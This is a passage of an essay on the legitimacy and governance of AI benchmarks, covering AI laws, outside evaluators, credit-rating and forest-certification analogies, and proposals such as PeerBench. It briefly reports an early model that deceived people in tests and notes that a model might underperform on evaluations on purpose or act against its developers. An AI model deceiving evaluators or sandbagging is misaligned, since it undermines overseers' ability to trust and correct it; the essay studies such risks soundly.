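Combining tests reduces the damage from one faulty benchmark. But scores on similar tests tend to rise and fall together, so a set with five mathematics tests and one law test would mostly measure mathematics. The method also needs scores for many models, which favours benchmarks that developers already use. A company that reported a mathematics score in 2024 to impress customers might therefore have unknowingly helped decide which models the EU would regulate.

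This is only a proposal, and the Act gives the Commission other evidence to consider. The method would matter most for very capable models trained with little computing power, since the largest models already count because of the computing power they needed. Hobbhahn also leads Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies. He knows the subject well, but his organisation could benefit if more companies had to run such tests.

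### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise the results of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

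New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

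None of these laws seems to require a particular benchmark. California and New York leave the choice of tests largely to developers, who therefore keep much of the freedom they would lose under the imaginary licensing law, but the public has no guarantee that they will choose demanding tests. If a developer's framework relies on a test for biological weapons that is too easy to pass, the developer can follow the framework and still release a dangerous model. An Illinois auditor might notice this, but only if the audit covers the choice of tests as well as whether the developer ran them.

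### Outside evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, often test models before release. They depend largely on developers for access. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. This disclosure let readers take the restriction into account, but an evaluator that couldn't publish anything without approval would have no way to warn them.

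Evaluators can still deliver bad news. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version after further training. Anthropic acted responsibly here, but it did not have to invite Apollo or tell anyone what Apollo found.

Some campaigners for AI safety think this arrangement mainly serves the developers. A company gets free or cheap testing and can advertise that independent experts have examined its model, while the experts need to stay on good terms with the company to examine the next one. The campaigners also object that outsiders must show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. US drug law had a similar gap until 1962, because manufacturers did not have to prove that a new drug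 worked before selling it.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht supports evaluations but worries about what happens when nobody acts on them. He was writing around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when companies regularly published alarming test results and released the models anyway. He argued that the releases were a scandal if the results showed serious danger, but that evaluators were losing credibility through false alarms if the results only showed where the technology was heading. Each time a model did no obvious harm after an alarming result, it would be easier for opponents of regulation to dismiss the next one.

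Leicht also thinks that evaluators should keep their distance from campaigns to make evaluation compulsory. Some donors funded both the evaluators and the campaigns. Dan Hendrycks, whose centre advises benchmark makers on how to influence the field, helped draft an earlier California safety bill while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Leicht says Hendrycks resolved this conflict of interest, but it probably reduced support for the bill. Leicht proposes that commercial evaluators do the testing while governments and independent groups decide what to test.

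Defenders of the evaluators reply that lawmakers can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. Voluntary work trains testers, exposes bad methods and gives legislators something specific to write into law. There is good evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and California later made such frameworks compulsory. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to use qualified outside evaluators in many cases. The European Union noted in its 2026 amendment that the code has limited legal effect, but developers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

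Voluntary practice has led to law, as the defenders say, but legislators have mostly copied the parts that companies had already accepted. Publishing a framework is much less demanding than keeping a model off the market after it fails a test. Illinois's audits go further and will also give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, though it will still matter who picks the auditor and who pays.

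Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want a law that would deal with the burden of proof directly. They describe how developers usually test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design safer "proxy" tasks that need similar abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer treats it as safe to release. Write $D$ for "the model can do the dangerous task" and $P$ for "the model can do the proxy task". The developer's conclusion follows only if

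$$D \rightarrow P,$$

that is, only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. Suppose the proxy for building a weapon is a written chemistry exam. A model that fails the exam but can guide someone through the practical steps would pass as safe. The evaluators also have to get the model's best performance, and they have to have thought of every important way it could cause harm.

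Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, the developer would have to stop. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions where the danger is that people will misuse a model, because evaluators can find out what criminals know and compare the model with that. They don't see how anyone can yet justify the assumptions for a model that might act against its developers, since it could find routes to harm that humans have missed, or do badly on evaluations on purpose.

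Applied strictly, their rule could therefore halt much of the most advanced work, which its critics would consider far too great a loss. But a regulator could adopt only the first half of the proposal and require developers to explain in public why, for example, a chemistry exam predicts whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Developers could then no longer justify the test merely by saying that other companies use it.

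### Credit ratings

American regulators once relied heavily on credit ratings, another kind of score that people had first bought by choice. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, and investors paid for them to learn which companies were likely to repay their debts. Bank regulators started using ratings in the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote them into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold to survive losses. Brokers could now hold less against a bond if recognized agencies rated it highly.

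The SEC at first recognized only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. According to White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, the SEC added just four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. The agencies had also begun charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who bought them.

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were now selling "regulatory licenses" as well as information. Suppose a rating costs a company $100,000 and saves it $150,000 in interest because investors trust the agency. If the agency becomes careless and loses that trust, the saving disappears and the company stops buying ratings. But if regulations make any highly rated bond easier to sell, and this saves the company $200,000, it will keep paying for ratings even if investors learn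 nothing from them. The agency's long list of customers is then much weaker evidence that its work is good.

The credit rating agencies still rated Enron a safe investment a few days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2006 Congress made it easier for new agencies to win recognition, but it barred the SEC from regulating how agencies reached their ratings. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those it had rated that highly in 2006.

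Regulation was only one cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall, and the banks that paid for the ratings wanted high ones. But the rules made it harder for investors to ignore the agencies and gave many banks and funds a legal reason to prefer highly rated securities, whatever they privately thought of them.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge whether a borrower is reliable. It also gave the SEC more power over the rating agencies. The three largest agencies still produce more than 90% of the ratings in use, partly because private contracts and investment funds' own rules continue to refer to their ratings. Regulators can therefore withdraw their approval of a score without restoring people's freedom to choose whether to use it.

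Unlike rating agencies, most makers of AI benchmarks don't charge for their work, so they don't collect a fee every time a law gives people a reason to use it. No regulator has yet recognized a short list of approved makers, either. Companies that audit AI developers could resemble rating agencies more closely. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who fails a model risks losing a customer. If a state also approves only a few auditors, even a bad one may have plenty of work.

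### Forest certification

Private rules can gain public authority more gradually. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies wood from forests whose owners agree to follow its environmental and social rules. Independent auditors inspect the forests. Nobody has to join, but large retailers such as Home Depot have promised to favour certified wood, often after pressure from campaigners.

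The political scientist Benjamin Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, asks how a private programme can make rules without any power from a government. He describes three kinds of support. A forest owner may join because it helps to sell wood (pragmatic legitimacy), because she thinks the rules are right (moral legitimacy), or because she can hardly imagine doing business any other way (cognitive legitimacy). A programme that relaxes its rules to attract more owners may gain pragmatic support but lose moral support from environmental groups.

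Popular benchmarks have plenty of pragmatic support, since a good score helps sell a model or publish a paper. They may also have cognitive support from students who run inherited tests without thinking about them. Neither kind of support shows that people think it is right for a benchmark's maker to set rules for the field, let alone for everyone else.

Bernstein and Cashore (2007) argue in *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* that a certification programme starts with a few members who join because it costs them little. Wider support follows as buyers and campaigners put pressure on other companies. They hold that the programme has political legitimacy only when a community accepts its shared rules as appropriate and justified. Members then stay and argue when a decision goes against them, instead of leaving for a less demanding one.

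AI developers don't behave like this yet. Baack and colleagues found that developers mostly advertise tests that no other developer reports. A company that dislikes its score can usually report a different test, so it has little need to accept an unfavourable result or argue for better rules.

Bernstein and Cashore mainly explain how people come to accept private rules, but people can accept unfair rules. The FSC's voting system also gives it some claim to fairness. It divides members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, and balances richer and poorer countries within each chamber, so a timber company can't win a vote simply by bringing in more companies. No widely used AI benchmark gives comparable votes to developers, independent researchers and the people whom AI systems affect, such as Hana and her patients.

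Even with these procedures, European lawmakers did not make FSC certification a substitute for their own rules. Under EU timber rules that took effect in 2013, importers had to assess the risk that their wood was illegally logged. They could use a certificate as evidence of low risk but remained responsible if the wood turned out to be illegal.

Regulators could treat AI benchmarks the same way. A developer might cite its score on a well-known safety test, explain why the test is relevant to its product, and disclose any part it played in designing or paying for the test. Officials could reject the explanation, and another company could offer different evidence if the test was a poor fit for its product. This approach would use what researchers have learned from years of voluntary testing without giving the benchmark's maker the power to decide who may sell a model.

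## How can one tell when a benchmark's authority should be questioned?

Regulators, reviewers and hospitals that accept benchmark scores as one piece of evidence still have to decide which benchmarks deserve attention. The number of users won't help them much once people have to use a test. Buchanan and Keohane faced a similar problem with the World Trade Organization, because few countries can realistically stay out of it, whatever they think of its rules. The standard they developed for such institutions is a good starting point for benchmarks.

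### What Buchanan and Keohane require

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest standard for an institution's legitimacy, that states have agreed to it, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's agreement would also give tyrants a veto. Even the agreement of democracies is not enough. A weak democracy that stayed out of the WTO would suffer serious harm, so its membership is hardly voluntary. Its voters have little control over what officials in a distant institution do, and the institution's decisions also affect people in other countries who have no vote.

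They still give consent a role. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support it, perhaps by reaffirming its treaties from time to time. A few refusals would not make it illegitimate. For example, a democracy waging an unjust war could not discredit a body that existed to prevent such wars just by objecting to it.

Beyond consent, they set three conditions. One of them, minimal moral acceptability, requires that the institution not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. They set this bar low on purpose, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

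Comparative benefit means the institution must provide something people could not get without it. Its claim to authority weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and could be adopted without too much difficulty or expense.

An institution has integrity if it does not fall far short of its own procedures and goals. One example of a failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his circle, and critics accused the UN's oversight bodies of ignoring the organization's accountability rules.

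An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. But outsiders often can't tell whether it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to give outsiders information they can use without undue effort or expense, to justify controversial policies in public, and to let critics respond in time. If an institution refuses, outsiders have reason to doubt that it meets the conditions, just as a buyer has reason to doubt a used car when the dealer won't let a mechanic look at it.

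An institution must answer to more than the people already in charge. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Outsiders must also be able to challenge whom an institution answers to and what it is for. This requires independent groups that can check the institution's information and explain it to others. Because knowledge is scattered among these groups, officials can't predict what critics might piece together, so officials have a reason to behave well.

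### When people know the facts and still disagree

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that this standard treats political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. Buchanan and Keohane expect to demand more of institutions "as we gain greater clarity" about human rights. He replies that the problem is disagreement rather than a lack of clarity, since people dispute even whether it makes sense to talk of human rights. He imagines an international body that prevents irregular migration, which might benefit governments in rich and poor countries alike while harming would-be migrants. Complete information about these effects would not settle whose interests should count. He also thinks that giving reasons counts as accountability only if people who give bad ones face consequences.

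This is partly unfair, because Buchanan and Keohane discuss disagreement as well as uncertainty, and they define accountability to include the power to impose sanctions. But they rely mostly on information and discussion, which can leave people well informed and still divided. Benchmarks involve both uncertainty and disagreement. Experts can find and correct a test's official answers if some are wrong, but publishing the test's data won't settle a disagreement between nurses and developers about how much Amharic should count.

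Karlsson Schaffer also asks why the consent of democracies should be necessary if it is hardly voluntary. One possible answer is that a refusal can be informative even when agreement is not. A country that joins because staying out would hurt it too much reveals little by joining, but one that stays out despite the harm probably has a serious objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes a sensible limit to this argument from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that only refusals based on reasonable disagreement deserve respect. A company that drops a benchmark and publishes twenty of the benchmark's wrong answers has given a reason that others can check, unlike one that drops it only because it expects a bad score.

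### Questions to ask of a benchmark

The questions below are a new adaptation of Buchanan and Keohane's work, which was not about benchmarks, and they might not accept it. The last question takes account of Karlsson Schaffer's criticism by asking who has to act.

| Criterion for an international institution | Question for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democracies | Do the people who use the test still support it, and could they stop using it? |
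| Minimal moral acceptability | Does making or using the test seriously and persistently wrong anyone? |
| Comparative benefit | Is there a better test that people could adopt at a reasonable cost? |
| Integrity | Does the maker keep its own rules and promises? |
| Information for outsiders | Can an outsider find out enough to answer these questions? |
| Challenge and revision | Can the people affected challenge what the test measures, and who has to act if they are right? |

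The question about wrongs is easy to apply too broadly. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty to do something just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. A benchmark's maker does not wrong Hana merely by not writing an Amharic test that it could have written, but it would wrong its annotators if it kept giving them work that damaged their health.

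The question about information covers how the test's questions were chosen as well as who paid for it. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had all failed. Suppose that a new model and one of those five can each answer half of all possible questions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The old model would score close to zero on the selected questions and the new one about 50%. Anyone who didn't know how the organizers had chosen the questions would think the new model was far better.

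### Why some benchmarks should face stricter demands

In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz argues that the more power an institution has, the stricter the standards it should meet. She is concerned that institutions that make rules can threaten people's autonomy, both their ability to shape their own lives and their say in the rules they live under. She judges an institution's power by how many issues its rules cover, how much those issues matter to people, whether the rules apply to people directly or only after a national government adopts them, and what effects the rules have in practice.

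Scherz holds that every international institution must be open and useful. One that handles only narrow technical matters also needs the consent of democracies and must not itself violate human rights. A more powerful one must let people contest its decisions, and the most powerful must let individuals take part in making them. If a state would find it almost impossible to refuse a recommendation, she counts it as a rule that applies directly, whatever its official label. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that reviewers merely suggest is close to compulsory for a student like Daniel.

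A benchmark should face stricter demands when it is hard to stop using. Leaving lets people escape most of a benchmark's faults, so those who can't leave need someone who is obliged to listen to them. The demands should also be stricter the further the benchmark's consequences reach. Hana never used the tests that shaped her chatbot, so she can't stop using them and depends on someone else to consider her interests.

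If researchers have no alternative to a benchmark, they may have to keep using it, but they also have more reason to be strict about how its owners run it. Residents of a town with only one bridge may likewise have to keep crossing it while engineers repair it, but the lack of another bridge is a reason to inspect it more often. Buchanan and Keohane seem to suggest the opposite when they say that an institution might be legitimate despite a serious fault if people had no acceptable alternative. On that view, a benchmark that nobody can leave would deserve more patience. But they limit this exception to cases where having no institution at all would be grim, and where the institution has the means and the will to correct the fault. A benchmark usually wouldn't meet the first condition, because researchers could manage without it for a year.

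Adams, Scherz and Schmelzle (2019) stress in *Legitimacy beyond the state* that what legitimacy requires depends on an institution's purpose and context. Stricter demands therefore don't always mean giving everyone a vote. Scherz gives the example of courts, which may need to be less accountable to stay impartial. A benchmark's maker is in some ways like a court, so developers should be able to appeal against scoring errors but not vote on their own scores.

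### Two invented tests

Suppose Irina, who studies ancient Babylon, published a test a year ago that measures how well models read damaged clay tablets, and thirty specialists use it. A test of medical knowledge, by contrast, is ten years old and has 1,000 questions in English. Reviewers require a score on it in every paper about medical AI, and a regulator cites a score of 85% in its guidance as evidence that a chatbot is fit for hospital use.

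To keep the comparison fair, suppose that both tests have the same faults. About 5% of their official answers are wrong. Both makers promised to check the answers every year but missed last year's check. Both disclose on their websites that an AI company paid for part of the work. Each maker decides alone what to change, and neither has set a date for replacing its test.

**Support.** Any of the thirty specialists could drop the tablet test and still publish, so their continued use of it is good evidence that they find it helpful. Almost every paper on medical AI reports the medical test, but this is little evidence of what researchers think of it, since they can't safely leave it out.

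**Wrongs.** Neither maker mistreated its annotators or used anyone's records without permission, so both tests pass. If a hospital relied on the medical score to choose a chatbot for patients who speak no English, the fault would lie mainly with the hospital, and with the regulator if its guidance encouraged the mistake.

**Alternatives.** Nobody else has made a tablet test, and without Irina's the specialists would go back to trying models on tablets of their own choice. The medical test has a newer rival that covers current treatments. A laboratory would find it hard to switch alone, but the regulator could easily announce that it will accept either test for the next two years. Whoever made a test compulsory may be able to adopt an alternative even when no individual user can.

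The wrong answers also do more damage in the medical case. Among the specialists they lower most models' scores by a similar amount, so the ranking probably survives. The regulator needs to know whether a score is above 85%. Suppose that model X gets 88% of the 950 sound medical questions right. It also gives the medically correct answer to the fifty faulty ones, all of which the scoring program marks wrong. Model Y gets only 86% of the sound questions right but has memorized the official answers to the faulty ones from the internet. Their scores are

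$$X = \frac{0.88 \times 950}{1000} = 83.6\%, \qquad Y = \frac{0.86 \times 950 + 50}{1000} = 86.7\%.$$

The better model misses the threshold and the worse one passes.

One missed check, even a promised one, is not the pattern of egregious failures that Buchanan and Keohane have in mind. Irina can write to all thirty users in an afternoon to tell them about the lapse. The maker of the medical test may not know which hospitals rely on it, so the maker should announce the lapse publicly. The regulator should stop citing the threshold until someone has done the check.

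**Information.** The specialists can read the tablets and judge Irina's answers for themselves, so publishing the questions is enough for them. A hospital manager isn't qualified to assess the 1,000 questions in the medical test, so she needs an independent audit that she can understand.

**Challenge.** Suppose some specialists want models to lose marks for guessing at a broken sign, and Irina disagrees. They can argue with her at a conference and, if she won't change her test, write their own. Now suppose patients' groups want models to lose more marks for missing a heart attack than for a mistake about a rare rash, and the maker of the medical test disagrees. Patients can't opt out of the result. The regulator has to hear them because it chose to rely on the score. It can set its own weights or stop using the test.

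So Irina's test can keep the modest authority its users give it while she corrects the answers. Researchers may still find the medical test useful, but the regulator should stop treating 85% as evidence of fitness, and reviewers should accept the newer test. The makers behaved identically, so these conclusions differ because of what other people do with the scores.

Some faults would discredit either test. If Irina had secretly given the funding company her answers, she would have deceived all thirty users about what they were adopting, and their small number would not excuse her. If museums later began to award translation contracts by tablet score, her private decisions would affect people's livelihoods, and those people could fairly ask more of her even though she had not changed the test's questions. It is worth asking all six questions again when a reviewer, funder or official starts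 to require a score.

### Making it easier to leave or to complain

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing institution by leaving it, which he called exit, or by pressing it to change, which he called voice. The tablet specialists can easily do both, but patients can do little of either about the medical test. A remedy for a benchmark's faults can help by making exit easier or complaints harder to ignore.

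Benchmark makers have already tried scheduled retirement. Wohnig and colleagues list LiveBench, which refreshes its questions every month, and the ARC-AGI series. Retirement mainly makes it easier for researchers to leave a benchmark. They may stay with a worse test because nobody wants to move first, and a published end date lets them all move together. However, scores from different versions are hard to compare, and the schedule depends on the maker's goodwill, since a single team runs LiveBench, for example, and could stop.

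Some organizations also disclose their funding, notably Epoch AI since the dispute over FrontierMath. Disclosure takes little effort, and the need for it is growing. In *New Product*, LMArena announced a commercial evaluation service whose intended customers include model labs, the kind of company it ranks. Esposito and Zhang write that most organizations behind the leading evaluations have some tie to the systems they evaluate, through employment, funding or access. If that is right, readers need to know how strong each tie is.

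Reporting in a common format would help outsiders compare what makers and developers disclose. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project that has collected results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks. One of the project's clearest findings was that the documentation is thin.

Published rules for revising a test have been tried less. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before adopting it. A benchmark's maker could announce each change a month ahead and show how it would alter existing scores. Speech laboratories commented on Pallett's drafts in a similar way in 1986, but the discussion was private and included only the laboratories he consulted.

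Other projects help people build alternatives. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) announced in January 2026 that Google's Kaggle platform would let anyone design and share a benchmark. The French government has developed compar:IA, which collects people's preferences between AI answers, mostly in French, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026). Both projects make exit easier, but neither gives anyone a say in the tests that reviewers already expect.

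### Community-governed testing

PeerBench is an attempt to give many people that say. Wohnig and colleagues want benchmarking to resemble a supervised exam run by a community of "validators". In each round, a validator writes a secret set of questions. Before testing any models, she publishes a hash of the questions, a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters them. She then tests the models, and other validators inspect and rerun some of her questions, chosen using a public source of random numbers. After about a month she publishes everything, and nobody uses those questions for scoring again.

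Only models that were released before a validator wrote her questions can take part. The other validators rate her questions, and highly rated sets count for more in the final ranking. Each validator also pays a deposit, which she can lose for cheating or poor work.

A prototype is online, but the proposal still lacks a fair scoring system that resists collusion, which Wohnig and colleagues leave to future work. They also concede that good questions are hard to write, which makes it wasteful to discard them all every month. By the paper's own standards, users should know that Forest AI lists PeerBench among its products in *AI Validation Infrastructure* and that the company's chief executive, Ruben Wolff, was an adviser on the paper.

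A deeper problem with the reputation system is that a validator's standing as a reviewer rises when her ratings are close to the final ones. This is reasonable if the question is whether an answer is correct. But suppose nine validators admire an English-only test of medical advice, and a tenth, who works with Amharic speakers, gives it two out of ten. The system would treat her rating as bad reviewing and give her opinion less weight in the next round. Karlsson Schaffer's complaint applies almost exactly, because the system would treat a disagreement about what matters as a mistake.

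### Weighting scores by people's priorities

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, would build such disagreements into the score. He borrows conjoint analysis from market research. Researchers show people imaginary options that combine several qualities, such as speed and accuracy, and work out from their answers how much they value each. If group $h$ gives quality $k$ the weight $w_{hk}$, and the group itself counts for $a_h$, the overall weight of that quality is

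$$\bar{w}_k = \frac{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}{\sum_h a_h}.$$

Suppose developers put 90% of their weight on English and 10% on Amharic, while nurses in Ethiopia put 20% on English and 80% on Amharic. Model A scores 90 in English and 50 in Amharic, and model B scores 80 and 70. If the two groups count equally, English gets a weight of 55%, and B wins by 75.5 to 72. If developers count four times as much as nurses, English gets 76%, and A wins by 80.4 to 77.6.

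Whoever sets $a_h$ can therefore choose the winner. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible bases for the weights, but these could easily conflict. He would also let the weights shift gradually as people's priorities change. The method is still theoretical, with no results from real users, but it would require someone to state the weights openly. An ordinary average of English and Amharic scores also has weights, though its maker may never have had to defend them.

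### Would formal governance make things worse?

Rules and committees can move more slowly than AI does. OpenAI's score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose ninefold between July and November 2026. A committee that took a year to approve a test might finish after models had solved it. The standards for the EU's AI Act came late, and Wohnig and colleagues accept that their own scheme would give researchers slower feedback. Hardt's evidence from ImageNet also suggests that open competition can produce sound rankings without much governance.

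Delay matters less for some decisions than for others. A benchmark's maker can correct a wrong answer the same day and report it afterwards. Deciding what a medical benchmark is for, or whose mistakes do the most harm, should take longer, and those questions change more slowly than models do. Wohnig and colleagues would also keep open tests for everyday research and use supervised ones only to certify results, which would preserve most of the speed researchers value.

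Capture is a harder problem. Large companies can send experts to every meeting, much as rich countries send bigger and better-resourced teams to treaty negotiations. Openness doesn't always help. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that negotiators who bargain in public may take more extreme positions to impress their supporters. But the ties that Esposito and Zhang describe suggest that informal benchmarking can be captured too. A committee that publishes its votes and its members' funding at least lets outsiders see who won. Nobody has run such a committee alongside an independent benchmark maker for long enough to know which resists pressure better.

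Governance could also entrench the companies and benchmark makers that are already ahead. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest submission fees, with public money to help academics take part, but a small company might still struggle to pay. A short official list of approved tests would be a bigger danger, as the SEC's list of credit rating agencies was. A regulator could avoid a fixed list by publishing the criteria a test must meet and letting each approval expire after two years. Newcomers could then apply on the same terms as everyone else, though they would still need money to build a test that qualifies.
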